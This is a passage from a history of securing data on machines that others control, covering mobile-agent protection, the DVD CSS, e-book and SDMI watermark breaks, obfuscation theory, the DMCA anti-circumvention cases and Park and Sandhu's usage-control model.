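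Time-limited protection suits secrets that lose their value quickly. A customer's price limit for a camera is worthless to the shop once the customer has bought one, but a credit card number stays useful for years, and a diagnosis may matter for life. The other parties that deal with the agent also have to enforce the expiry date, because a hostile host can give the agent a false date.

Hohl acknowledged in 2000 that nobody knew whether any scrambling method was hard enough to break, or how to calculate a safe expiry date. Other researchers confirmed the first doubt in 2001, at least for a general method, by showing that no technique can hide the workings of every program. Scrambling might still delay an attacker, but the owner needs to know for how long, and that depends on the skill and tools of an unknown opponent. Scrambling also doesn't prevent the ten-run search, since the shop can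 learn the price limit by watching which offers the agent accepts.

### Traces that show who cheated

Giovanni Vigna's approach was to let the host cheat and to catch it afterwards. Vigna (1998), in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, described a way to detect attacks on an agent's code, its data and the order in which it executes its instructions. Hohl sets out the procedure:

1. While the agent runs, the host records which instructions it executes and every value that comes from outside, such as a price from the shop's database. This record is the trace.
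2. The host calculates a short digest of the trace and another of the agent's final state. It signs both and sends them to the next host with the agent, but keeps the trace itself.
3. The next host signs a receipt for the state it received, so that it cannot later claim to have received a different one.
4. If the owner suspects fraud when the agent returns, the owner asks each host for its trace and checks it against the signed digest.
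5. The owner runs the agent again from its original state, using the outside values in the trace. If the final state does not match the digest that the host signed, the host did not run the agent correctly.

If the second shop changed its rival's price from $280 to $380, the owner would catch the change by rerunning the agent. The agent already had the price in memory when it arrived at the second shop, so in the rerun the price would stay at $280 and the agent would make a different choice.

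A shop that hosts the agent can read its price limit without leaving any sign in the execution trace. It can also enter a false price or stock level as an outside value, and the owner's second run of the agent will reproduce the false value. Hohl suggested that whoever supplies an input should sign it. That helps when the input comes from a bank or another third party, but a shop can sign its own false statement. A host can also run two copies of the agent, use one to produce a correct trace, and misuse the other.

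In Vigna's scheme, an agent's owner checks a run only when suspicious. Hohl tested a variant in which the next host checks every run on an untrusted host before continuing. His test agent visited three hosts, and he treated only the middle one as untrusted. Protected agents took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as unprotected ones when they did a lot of calculation, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as long when they did little. The slowdown is modest for a scheme that detects attacks earlier, but two neighbouring hosts that work together can still conceal an attack. The measurements also exclude the time needed to send code over a network, because Hohl ran all the hosts inside one program.

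Like the hospital, the agent's owner also needs some way to penalise a cheat, and Hohl left that question open.

### Sealed hardware at the host

The remaining defence was Kent's tamper-resistant module with the parties reversed. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán, in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, proposed that each host install a sealed processing environment that the host's operator could not inspect. It holds a private key that the operator does not know. The agent's owner encrypts the agent with the matching public key, so only the environment can decrypt and run it. The owner then relies on the hardware's manufacturer and whoever certifies it, instead of on each shop.

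If the seal holds, the shop cannot read the price limit or interfere with the comparison, but it still supplies the prices and the network connection and can switch the device off. Hohl reported in 2000 that no manufacturer was making such devices, because no commercial application created a demand for them. The shop would have had to buy equipment that mainly protected customers from the shop, which is the same commercial obstacle that ABYSS had met.

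### Why mobile agents did not spread

Researchers built many mobile-agent systems, but very few people used them. Hohl's public list had 72 systems in 2000, and in *Mobile Agents* Johansen later put the total at more than 100, most of which he thought added little. The field's main conference met for the last time in 2002. Roth wrote in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents* (2004) that the only mobile agents in widespread use were malware. In 2007, Carzaniga and colleagues found virtually no real-world applications.

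Hostile hosts were a serious obstacle to buying and selling. In their survey of secure transactions by mobile agents, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle judged untrusted hosts to be the hardest security problem. Carzaniga and colleagues called security "arguably" the primary reason for the failure of mobile agents as a whole, but their argument there was mostly about protecting the host. A server that returns a document on request is much easier to secure than one that runs any program a stranger sends it.

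Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, listed ten reasons why mobile agents failed. Only two concern hostile hosts, which can "brainwash" an agent and from which it cannot keep secrets. The other eight include poor performance, the difficulty of testing a program that moves between unfamiliar computers, and the lack of a common infrastructure. An agent that collects information also grows at every stop, so it can use more bandwidth than a series of ordinary requests. Web search engines such as Google removed much of the need for agents to look for information.

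These are the recollections of people who worked in the field, and nobody seems to have measured how much each obstacle mattered. Closed networks offer a rough test, because one organisation owns all the hosts and has little reason to fear them. Kotz and colleagues argued that many, perhaps most, applications did not need a solution to the hard security problems, and gave the example of a university running large calculations on its idle workstations. Telephone companies could likewise use mobile agents to manage their own networks. Mobile agents should have done well on closed networks if hostile hosts were the main obstacle, but they did not, even in network management, where Carzaniga and colleagues found that agents did reduce communication but that established products already did the job.

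## How the first trusted clients were broken, and why, 1999 to 2002

Few mobile agents ran on a hostile host, because few people used them. Copy protection for films, books and music did reach hostile owners, and between September 1999 and October 2000 outsiders defeated three prominent schemes. Better engineering could have prevented some of the problems, but in each case whoever set the policy also relied on a client that someone else controlled.

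### The DVD's Content Scramble System

Film studios feared piracy of DVDs more than piracy of video cassettes, because people can copy a digital file repeatedly without losing quality. In 1996, before they began selling DVDs in early 1997, the studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had proposed. The opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a lawsuit over the program that defeated CSS, describes the licences that manufacturers had to sign. Manufacturers paid an administrative fee of about $9,200 for each type of product, agreed to strict security requirements, and promised not to build players with a digital output that people could use for copying.

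CSS uses a chain of keys. The studio encrypts the film with a title key and encrypts the title key with a disc key. The disc carries 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. Every licensed player contains a few of these player keys. It uses one to decrypt the disc key, uses the disc key to decrypt the title key, and uses the title key to decrypt the film. A check value on the disc lets the player confirm that it has the right disc key.

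The designers assumed that hundreds of licensed manufacturers would keep the method and the player keys secret, but one careless licensee could expose them. Some of those manufacturers made software that played DVDs on personal computers. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms took one of these programs apart and found the method and the keys. A Norwegian court later found that the program had left its keys more or less in the open.

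In October Johansen published DeCSS, a Windows program that copies a film from a DVD to the hard disk as an ordinary file. The picture is virtually identical to the original. Johansen said he had wanted to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player.

If a CSS player key leaked, the studios could omit that key's version of the disc key from new discs, so that players relying on it could no longer open them. This did not protect discs already sold, and by 2000 the studios had released more than 4,000 films. The remedy soon became useless for new discs too, because the cipher was so weak that the other player keys were exposed as well. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that anyone with one player key could work out others, since all of them unlock the same disc key. Omitting every exposed key would have stopped honest customers' players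 from playing new discs.

Stevenson also showed how to recover a disc key without a player key. CSS keys are 40 bits long, which he attributed to American export rules on encryption. There are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and an attacker can test guesses against a check value on the disc. Flaws in the cipher cut the search to about 34 million steps, and a personal computer of the time could recover a disc key in less than 18 seconds. The studios could not switch to a stronger cipher without replacing the players in more than five million American homes.

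A longer key and a cipher that outside experts had examined would have prevented Stevenson's attack, but they would not have stopped Johansen's group, who took the keys from a licensed player. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made this point in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999), a few weeks after the release of DeCSS. A software player has to decrypt the film to show it, so both the key and the decrypted film are in the computer's memory, where the owner can find them. Manufacturers were supposed to disguise how their players worked, but Schneier thought this would delay an attacker by only a couple of weeks. He accepted that the scheme would be safe if decryption and display both happened inside tamper-proof hardware, though he considered such hardware "largely a myth".

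### Stephen King's e-book

On 14 March 2000 the publisher Simon & Schuster released *Riding the Bullet*, a 16,000-word story by Stephen King, only as an e-book. Milliot (2000) reported in *King Title Goes E-Book Exclusive* that the publisher had encrypted the file to prevent printing, hoping to stop widespread copying. Blessing, in *After Riding the Bullet*, gives the publisher's count of 500,000 downloads in the first few days. Unprotected copies were online two days after the release.

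Nobody seems to have established publicly how the attackers cracked Stephen King's e-book. The pirated file had cover art that appeared only in the edition from Glassbook, which distributed the story in Adobe's PDF format. The Register's *Stephen King e-book cracked and distributed free* (2000) left open whether the attackers had exploited Glassbook's key or Adobe's encryption. Glassbook accepted that the file was probably its own and promised a new version of its software with 64-bit keys.

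The story's low price did not protect it. The suggested price was $2.50, and Amazon and some other shops gave the story away for the first two weeks, so hardly anyone needed a pirated copy to save money. A Simon & Schuster spokesman thought some people simply saw breaking the protection as a fun challenge. A policy setter therefore cannot assume that attackers will leave a cheap work alone.

The publisher had also released *Riding the Bullet* through several other companies, each with its own protection. One of them sold the Rocket eBook, a dedicated reading device that may well have been harder to attack than a program on a personal computer. But a more secure device could not keep the text from being copied once somebody had broken the protection on the Glassbook edition.

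Glassbook could not recover this book, though it could improve its software for the next one. The story's 16,000 words take up roughly 100 kilobytes as plain text, small enough to send by e-mail. Somebody typing at 50 words a minute could also have copied the story from the screen in under five and a half hours, which no improvement to the software would have prevented. Stefik had conceded in 1997 that re-recording could not be prevented either.

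The damage to the publisher was small. Internet companies quickly removed the pirated copies from the few sites that had them. According to BetaNews' *Pirates Nab Stephen King E-book* (2000), Glassbook's president, Len Kawell, said that piracy was inevitable and that "there is no technological solution" to it, but that his company was still filling thousands of orders a day.

### The music industry's watermarks

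The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, planned to use watermarks to limit which recordings portable players and other devices would accept. A watermark is a set of small changes to a recording that a detector can find but a listener cannot hear. A robust watermark survives compression, and a fragile one does not. A device that finds the robust mark without the fragile one can refuse the song, because somebody has probably compressed it to share it online.

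An SDMI device would have to recognise marked songs and reject some of them but, unlike a DVD player, would not need to keep the content secret from its owner. Because the device relied on these marks, its designers had to assume that nobody could remove a robust mark, or repair a fragile one, without spoiling the sound.

In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to test this. For each of four watermarking technologies, it supplied one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. Entrants had about three weeks to produce a version of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could submit attempts to an online checker, but they received no description of the technologies and no detector to study.

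A team including researchers from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four, according to the checker's replies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues describe comparing the marked and unmarked versions of the first song to find out what each technology had changed. One technology added very short echoes that changed every fiftieth of a second, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps. These details led the researchers to a patent that described the scheme and probably identified the company behind it. The method SDMI had kept from the entrants was therefore already public.

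Both of the team's attacks on one technology passed SDMI's own listening test, and the researchers were confident that they could refine the others, although some people argued that the attacks had damaged the sound. SDMI also set two challenges that did not involve removing watermarks. The team claimed no confirmed result for either, because the checker for one never worked properly and SDMI supplied no music for the other.

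The contest was easier for the designers than real use would have been. Craver and colleagues noted that a would-be infringer would have more information than SDMI had given the entrants, and that no website agreement would make an infringer stop after three weeks. Anyone who owned an SDMI device could also test altered songs on it for as long as they liked.

SDMI was still choosing its technology, so it could have tried another watermark. Switching after a launch would have been much harder. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, argued that a software detector would be pointless because owners could replace it. A hardware detector might become ineffective within days, while customers expect to keep their equipment for years. Customers would also have no reason to prefer a player with a detector, since it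 would do less than one without.

### One break serves everyone

In August 2000, a month before SDMI announced its contest, Schneier generalized from the DVD and e-book failures. He argued that a client that shows a protected work must contain everything needed to unlock it, and that the computer's owner, who controls the machine, can copy the client's secrets or disable its checks. Someone who succeeds can then write a program that lets anyone do the same with a few clicks.

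Schneier's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* uses two imaginary people to explain the problem. Joe User wants a free copy of a film or a program and has no special skills. Jane Hacker can take software apart and enjoys doing it. Schneier thought that almost any measure would stop Joe but that none would stop Jane. Nearly everybody is like Joe, but once Jane publishes a tool that breaks a scheme, they can all use it. Schneier estimated that secure hardware might delay professional pirates by a few years, but that attackers would break any software version within weeks.

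His examples included online games. *Quake* players used programs that reacted faster than a person could and evaded every attempt by the designers to detect them. Some game companies responded by holding the final rounds of tournaments at trade shows, on computers they controlled, so that they no longer had to rely on a trusted client.

Schneier also described a case in which stopping Joe is enough. Some companies sold e-mail that deleted itself after a certain date. The smarter ones emphasised that their software reduced a customer's legal liability, since honest employees may forget to delete old messages that an opponent's lawyers might demand years later. They did not claim it was absolutely reliable against malicious recipients. In the same way, the hospital might send the patient's record in a viewing program that deletes it after 30 days. This would remove copies the insurer forgot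 to delete, which may be the most likely problem, but would not stop an administrator determined to keep the record.

A short calculation shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose a million people own a player, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting its secret. The chance that a particular owner fails is 1 − 1/1,000,000. For the secret to survive, all million owners must fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

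1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

where *e* is about 2.718. With the same tiny chance for each owner, the result for other numbers of owners is:

| Owners | Chance that at least one extracts the secret |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99% |

The last row roughly matches the number of American households with a DVD player in 2000. To keep the risk below 1 per cent with a million owners, a designer would have to reduce each owner's chance to about one in 100 million.

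Skill is not spread evenly, but that hardly changes the result. If only ten of the million owners are experts, each with a one-in-ten chance, and nobody else has any, the average chance is still one in a million and the chance that somebody succeeds is 65 per cent. The assumption that each owner's success is independent of the others' is more doubtful. If a design has no flaw that the experts can find, they will all fail, and if it has an obvious flaw, several may succeed at once. They may also work together, as Johansen's group did. The calculation therefore cannot predict when somebody will break a given product, but it shows that a product sold to millions is not safe just because almost nobody could break it.

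If the hospital uses a commercial viewing program with five million users, the risk depends on all of those users, not just the insurer's 200 employees. Any of them could publish a tool for breaking the program, and that tool may also work on the insurer's computers.

### The darknet

The tool is one thing that one person can share with everybody, and the unlocked work is another. Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital works without permission, including copied discs and file-sharing networks. (The word later acquired other meanings.) They made three assumptions:

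- Some users will be able to obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
- Fast connections link the users to each other.

If all three hold, a protection system has to stop every user from releasing the work, because the others can get it from whoever releases it first. This is true whether that person broke the encryption, filmed the screen or obtained the work before it was protected.

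The paper introduces the phrase "break once, break everywhere" for systems in which breaking one client shows how to break all the others. CSS is its prime example. In a stronger system, an attacker would have to start again with each client. This would protect other people's clients from the published tool, but not the works that the broken client had already opened. The researchers also note that vendors had begun to build systems they could update after a break, which became the main strategy of later disc formats.

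How much a protection system achieves depends on the network through which copies can spread. Before the mid-1990s, people exchanged tapes and floppy disks with friends, and a copy could take weeks to reach somebody. Websites with large collections of music had appeared by 1998, but copyright owners could find and threaten whoever ran them. Napster, which started in 1999, left the music on its users' computers and kept only a central index, which became the target of lawsuits. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a small fraction of its users supplied most of the files, so lawyers could concentrate on them.

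The researchers reasoned that even a sophisticated protection system would be useless if everyone could instantly get anything that anyone had released. But if people shared only within small, isolated groups, each group would need its own source, and even a system as weak as CSS would be highly effective. Real networks were somewhere in between, and the researchers called for measurements of how fast works spread through them. They had no such measurements themselves, so they relied on trends in storage and internet speed to forecast that efficient darknets would survive. They also acknowledged that lawsuits had been effective against every network with a global index.

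The researchers thought sellers should compete with the darknet on convenience and price. This was unusual advice from Microsoft employees, although the paper states that the opinions are their own. Strong protection makes a legal copy less useful than a pirated one, so a seller who adds more of it may lose customers. The DVD offers some support for their advice, and shows that a business can survive a broken trusted client, because sales exceeded the industry's "wildest expectations" even though anyone could download a program to copy the discs.

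The paper's argument covers works sellers distribute to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. It explicitly excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. Few strangers would want a patient's record, and no large group of owners would be trying to release it. Biddle and colleagues also thought selling to companies was less risky, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks.

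The researchers were more hopeful about fingerprinting, in which the seller puts a different hidden mark in each buyer's copy. The hospital's separate reference number for each recipient is a simple version. The client needs no detector, so the seller can keep the method and its keys secret. A buyer also cannot easily tell whether an attempt to remove the mark has worked. But several buyers can combine their copies to damage the marks, and the researchers expected sellers to have trouble proving in court who had leaked a work.

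### A theorem about disguised programs

Designers of software players had hoped to hide the key by making the program unintelligible, a technique called obfuscation. Schneier's claim that this never works for long was based on experience. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved a narrower claim mathematically.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" (2001) examined whether a general tool could turn any program into a "virtual black box". The new program must do the same job as the original, and anything that someone can efficiently work out from its code must also be something they could work out without the code, by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. With such a tool, a company could publish a program that contained a key and be confident that the code gave away nothing more than the outputs did.

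No such tool can exist, because there are programs on which it must fail. The core of the proof uses two programs, C and D, which share two long random strings, α and β:

1. C outputs β if its input is α. For any other input, it outputs only zeros.
2. D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 if not.
3. Suppose a person can only send inputs to C and D. If α is 128 bits long, there are about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so the person has practically no chance of guessing it. C returns nothing but zeros, and the person cannot distinguish it from a program that always outputs zeros.
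4. Suppose instead that the person has the code of both programs, disguised in any way whatever. They give C's code to D as its input. D outputs 1, which reveals that C is not the program that always outputs zeros.

The disguise cannot prevent step 4, because it has to preserve what both programs do. The person does not have to understand either program. Barak and colleagues then proved the result for a single program by combining C and D into one program with a switch. For circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, they used a more elaborate construction. They also built programs whose entire original code anyone can reconstruct from any disguised version.

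C and D are contrived, as the authors acknowledged. The theorem does not show that a particular DVD player must reveal its key, and some useful kinds of program may be possible to disguise. However, the authors also constructed encryption schemes that are secure by the usual definitions but reveal their key to anyone who has a program that encrypts with it. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a general disguising tool will protect the key of every secure encryption scheme.

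Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to efficiently tell their disguised versions apart. Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first plausible general method in 2013. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published one whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

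This was a major theoretical achievement, and cryptographers have derived many other tools from it. But the guarantee is only that the disguised program reveals no more than any other program of about the same size that does the same job. If the key can be extracted from every such program, it can also be extracted from the disguised one. The early methods were also far too slow for ordinary software.

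Even perfect virtual black-box obfuscation would not have protected films on DVD. The player's owner could not have extracted the key, but the player would still have had to output the film, and the owner could have recorded it. The owner could also have given other people copies of the whole obfuscated player without understanding it, as Kent had pointed out about shared programs in 1980. Obfuscation cannot protect data that a program has to show its operator, though it may protect secrets inside the program.

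By contrast, when a company runs the program on its own server, customers see only its inputs and outputs. The theorem proves that, for some programs, this protects secrets that no obfuscation could hide on the customer's machine.

### Making circumvention illegal

The studios and record companies also had the law. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and its section 1201 protects the technical measures that copyright owners use. Copyright law had previously governed what people did with a work, such as copying or performing it, but not how they gained access to it. *Anti-Circumvention*, a chapter in a law-school casebook, sets out the new rules, which distinguish between measures that control access and measures that protect a copyright owner's other rights, such as the right to copy:

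| | Access controls | Controls on copying and other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing the measure | Illegal | Not covered, though ordinary copyright law applies to the copying |
| Supplying tools for circumvention | Illegal | Illegal |

A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if somebody markets it for circumvention. Under the statute, a measure "effectively controls access" if, in normal operation, it requires information or a process authorised by the copyright owner before a user can access the work. A measure can therefore qualify even if a skilled person could break it in seconds.

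The ban on supplying tools targets the last step of Schneier's argument, in which someone publishes a tool that lets everyone else defeat trusted clients. Congress could not make the clients stronger, but it could threaten whoever published such a tool.

In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on its website. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In January 2000 the court ordered him to remove the program, and he responded by adding links to other sites that offered it, which the defendants called "electronic civil disobedience". After the trial in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan barred both the posting and the links.

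Corley's side argued that people needed DeCSS for lawful purposes, such as taking a short clip under fair use. Kaplan accepted that access controls can block fair uses along with illegal ones, but held that Congress had considered this problem and still banned the tools. The defendants also argued that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Kaplan agreed that code is expressive, but ruled that the government may regulate it because it also makes computers do things. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

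Every three years, officials can exempt certain lawful uses from the ban on circumvention. These exemptions do not cover tools, so someone allowed to circumvent a measure may still have no legal way to get a program that does it. The exemptions have been few and narrow, according to *Anti-Circumvention*. Officials let people unlock their mobile phones in 2009 but restricted this in 2012, and Congress had to pass a law in 2014 to restore it.

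The court could control Corley's website, but hundreds of other sites offered DeCSS by the time of the trial. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, and he was acquitted in 2003. Schneier had predicted these limits of legal enforcement in 1999. A person can reverse-engineer software in a country where that is legal, or do it anonymously, and punishing that person does not remove the resulting tool from circulation.

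Schneier did expect legal threats to keep such tools on hackers' websites and out of widely used free software such as Linux. That makes it somewhat harder for an ordinary user to find and install them. The law deters companies more than individuals, because companies are easy to find and have money to lose. An insurer is more like one of the licensed manufacturers than like Johansen. But Section 1201 applies only to copyrighted works, so a hospital would normally have to rely on privacy law and its contract with the insurer.

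Researchers who published under their own names also faced legal threats. Craver and colleagues had given up SDMI's small cash reward because accepting it meant signing away the right to discuss their findings. They planned to present their paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, the secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Edward Felten of Princeton and the rest of the team. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes his warning that disclosing what they had learned could expose them to "actions under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act". He argued that the agreement they had accepted to enter the contest did not permit disclosure.

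Felten (2001), in a statement also headed *Reading Between the Lines*, told the workshop on 26 April that the team was withdrawing the paper. By then the paper was as hard to suppress as DeCSS, because somebody had leaked Oppenheim's letter and a website had published both the letter and the full paper. The team presented its work in August at a security conference in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory, since he expected the organisations that had tried to stop the paper to continue their efforts.

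## Usage control takes the idea out of DRM, 2000 to 2004

In 2000, while outsiders were breaking the schemes that protected films, books and music, Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu of George Mason University in Virginia were studying how to use similar technology for documents that are not for sale. Over the next four years they developed this work into usage control, a general theory of how to decide what people may do with data. The theory gave policy setters a much better way to state their rules, but enforcing those rules after the data was released still required a trusted client.

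### Documents that nobody sells

Park, Sandhu and Schifalacqua gave two examples in *Security Architectures for Controlled Digital Information Dissemination*. The White House might send a document to the South Korean government and want to be sure that it did not reach North Korea, deliberately or by accident. General Motors might send each of its suppliers the technical description of a different part and want to stop them from passing the descriptions on. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin, where Schifalacqua worked at the time, paid for part of the research.

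The three researchers called this "payment-free" release and contrasted it with the "payment-based" release of commercial DRM. A music company wants as many customers as possible and can tolerate some leakage, which may even advertise its songs. A government that sends a secret document abroad wants very few people to read it, and a single leak may be unacceptable.

They compared eight ways to distribute a document. In two of them, the recipient gets an ordinary file, and the sender can only hope to trace a leak through hidden marks. In the other six, the sender encrypts the document and the recipient needs special software to open it. This software, which they called a "virtual machine", follows a "control set" that lists what the recipient may do.

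The sender can put the control set in three places:

- Inside the software. The same rules then apply to every document and every user.
- Inside the encrypted document. Each document can have its own rules, and the recipient can read it without a network connection. But once the recipient has stored the document, the sender cannot change the rules.
- On a separate server, the "control center". The sender can withdraw permission later, provided that the recipient's software has to contact the server again. A sender who grants unlimited rights at the first contact gives up that power.

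Park and his colleagues examined ten commercial products, seven of which kept the control set separate from the document. One of the seven, Adobe's Web Buy add-on for Acrobat Reader, opened an encrypted document only if the customer had a licence file, which the seller could tie to one computer's processor.

A hospital could use a control center to stop an insurer from opening a patient's record after a dispute. But if the insurer's software had to request permission every time, a network failure would also keep honest staff from reading the record. The control center also could not stop software that had been altered to skip the request. Park and colleagues compared the eight arrangements and marked the client software as vulnerable to attack in all six that use it. They proposed hidden marks as a second defence, but admitted that the marking technology of the time could not guarantee that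 a sender would trace a leak.

### A map with DRM in one corner

In *Towards Usage Control Models* (2002), Park and Sandhu mapped how this problem related to existing fields along two axes. One was whether the reference monitor runs on the provider's server or the recipient's machine, and the other was whether access depends on payment.

| | Payment-free release | Payment-based release |
|---|---|---|
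| Server-side monitor | Traditional access control; trust management | No established field |
| Client-side monitor | No established field | DRM |

Trust management lets a server authorize strangers by checking their digital credentials instead of looking up an account. A medical database, for example, might admit anyone who presents a valid certificate as a doctor. Like traditional access control, trust management protects data only while the data is on the server.

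Usage control was meant to cover every cell of the map, including systems with monitors on both the server and the client. The patient's record belongs in the lower left-hand cell because the hospital wants to control it on the insurer's machine but is not selling it. The White House document and the General Motors specifications belong there too.

Sandhu and Park thought real systems would probably use both server and client monitors, for better functionality and security. The server can remove anything the recipient doesn't need to see, and the client can then apply more detailed rules to the rest. This limits the damage if the client fails. For example, if a hospital removes psychiatric notes from a record before sending it to an insurer, the insurer can't leak them.

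The two researchers later replaced the payment axis with three purposes: protecting sensitive information, intellectual property and privacy. This was an improvement, since payment is a poor guide to why somebody wants to restrict a document.

### From prepaid credit to a general rule

In an access matrix, permission to read a file normally lasts until an administrator withdraws it, and the user can read the file any number of times. DRM companies wanted to sell permissions that ran out. In 2003 Sandhu and Park described the rule for a customer who pays in advance, which amounts to:

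allow *s* to use *o* only if credit(*s*) ≥ price(*o*)

then set credit(*s*) to credit(*s*) − price(*o*)

Here *s* is the customer and *o* is the work. Suppose the customer has $15 of credit and reading an e-book costs $10. Since 15 is at least 10, the monitor opens the book and reduces the credit to $5. If the customer asks again, the monitor denies the request, because 5 is less than 10.

Spending credit can change what a customer is permitted to do, without any action by an administrator. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu called credit a "mutable attribute", a recorded fact about a user or an object that changes as a result of use. They also let the price depend on the kind of use, so printing a book can cost more than reading it.

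The rule does not have to involve money. If the hospital gives the insurer five credits and makes each view use one credit, the formula becomes the hospital's limit of five views. The formula is a necessary but not sufficient condition, so the hospital can add its rule about named staff, and the monitor has to check both before it opens the record.

Rights languages had not gone this far. XrML, which descended from the Xerox language, could express that a student may play a song five times. But according to Park and Sandhu, it left the counting to the application that played the song, and could not express that three plays remain after the first two. In their model, the rule also specifies that each play reduces the number remaining.

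Charging by time requires a different update. If a music library charges $1 an hour and sends a bill later, the monitor can add up the cost when the customer stops listening. But if the customer has paid $2 in advance and the monitor subtracts the cost only at the end, the customer can listen for five hours and overspend by $3. Subtracting ten cents every six minutes lets the monitor stop the music when the credit runs out after two hours.

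The monitor then has to keep checking after it has granted access. Park and Sandhu called this "continuity" and applied it to much more than payment. A monitor might end a session if the user's certificate is revoked or the system enters an emergency mode. If only ten people may use a document at once, it might admit an eleventh and disconnect the user who started earliest.

DRM also supplied examples of obligations. In 2002 Park and Sandhu defined an obligation as something a user has to do after obtaining or using a right, such as paying a metered bill or sending the provider a report of what the user has played. They expected the software to ask for the user's agreement beforehand.

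They had changed the definition by 2003. An obligation now had to be something done before or during use, such as accepting a licence agreement or keeping an advertisement open on the screen. They changed it because a monitor decides whether to allow a request when somebody makes it, and cannot base that decision on a report that does not exist yet. Agreeing to send reports still counted as an obligation, but sending them became a "global obligation", which the core model leaves out.

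### How much of it came from DRM

Park and Sandhu gave DRM a good deal of credit. In their 2002 paper on originator control, they wrote that usage control was "originally based on the superdistribution paradigm", meaning Mori's scheme of free copies and metered use. The encrypted containers and client software in their early designs fit that description. In 2004 they said they had looked to the DRM community for inspiration to go beyond the usual bounds of access control.

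The quotation is weaker evidence than it appears, because Park and Sandhu used nearly the same words about DRM itself in *Towards an Engineering Framework for Usage Control and Digital Rights Management*, an undated paper from about the same time. On that account, usage control and DRM both grew out of superdistribution. The paper also states that usage control "has been known as" DRM in the commercial sector, so the two researchers had not yet settled whether DRM was the source of their idea, a special case of it or another name for it.

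The 2000 paper took its purpose from originator control rather than from DRM. Intelligence agencies already wanted to stop recipients from passing documents on, and researchers had been discussing originator control for more than a decade. Park and Sandhu called it a "must have" policy for usage control and used DRM's technology to extend it beyond a single organisation's computers.

For example, an insurer might want an outside doctor to review a patient's record. The doctor's software needs a licence to open the record. The hospital can issue that licence itself or send the insurer a "license-granting ticket" that lets the insurer issue one for this request. As long as the software on all three parties' computers follows the rules, the hospital keeps control of forwarding even though no central authority runs those computers.

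Several features of the core model also had precedents in access control. Park and Sandhu listed some of them:

- In 1997 Roshan Thomas and Sandhu had proposed "task-based authorization", in which a permission is good for one use or a fixed number of uses. That is close to a prepaid credit.
- "Provisional authorization", which other researchers published in 2000, makes a permission take effect only after the user has done something. This closely resembles an obligation that comes before use.
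- Tatyana Ryutov and Clifford Neuman had described conditions that a system checks during access. Park and Sandhu thought this work was possibly the closest to their own.

Military security had an even older example of an attribute that changes with use. Under a "high watermark" rule, the security level of a user's session starts at the lowest setting and rises when the user opens a more secret file.

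The case for DRM as the model's origin therefore differs for each part and is weakest for ongoing checks. Park and Sandhu complained that the rights languages of the time could not express such checks, and many of their own examples had nothing to do with DRM. The case is stronger for mutable attributes because prepaid and metered payment made it obvious why a permission should change with use, although Sandhu had already worked on permissions that run out.

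The case that usage control drew on DRM is strongest for the client-side monitor, which Sandhu and Park called a "hallmark" of DRM. Traditional access control and trust management both enforced their rules only on the server. Without DRM, usage control might still have had credits, obligations and repeated checks, but it would probably have been much less useful to a hospital whose data had already left its own systems.

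Park and Sandhu's contribution was to combine these parts in one model. In his 2003 dissertation, which Sandhu supervised, Park observed that research on access control, trust management and DRM had rarely influenced each other.

### When the customer needs protection from the provider

A usage report is also data about the user. In Park and Sandhu's example, a listener called Alice plays a song and has to send the distributor a record of what she played. The record may show her tastes and habits, and her payment details may go with it, so she might want to control what the distributor does with this information.

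Park and Sandhu called this "reverse" usage control because the parties exchange roles. The distributor is the provider of the song and Alice is its consumer, but Alice is the provider of the log and the distributor is its consumer. Alice may have the right to delete her name from the log. If the distributor promised her store credit in return for the log, it has an obligation to provide that credit.

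They listed four protections that a system might need to offer someone like Alice:

- She can see what information the system will record before it does so.
- She can refuse, though she may then have to give up some or all of her right to play the song.
- She can hide her identity, or let the distributor see only totals.
- She can monitor how the distributor uses the log.

The last of these creates a second log, this time about the distributor, which may need rules of its own.

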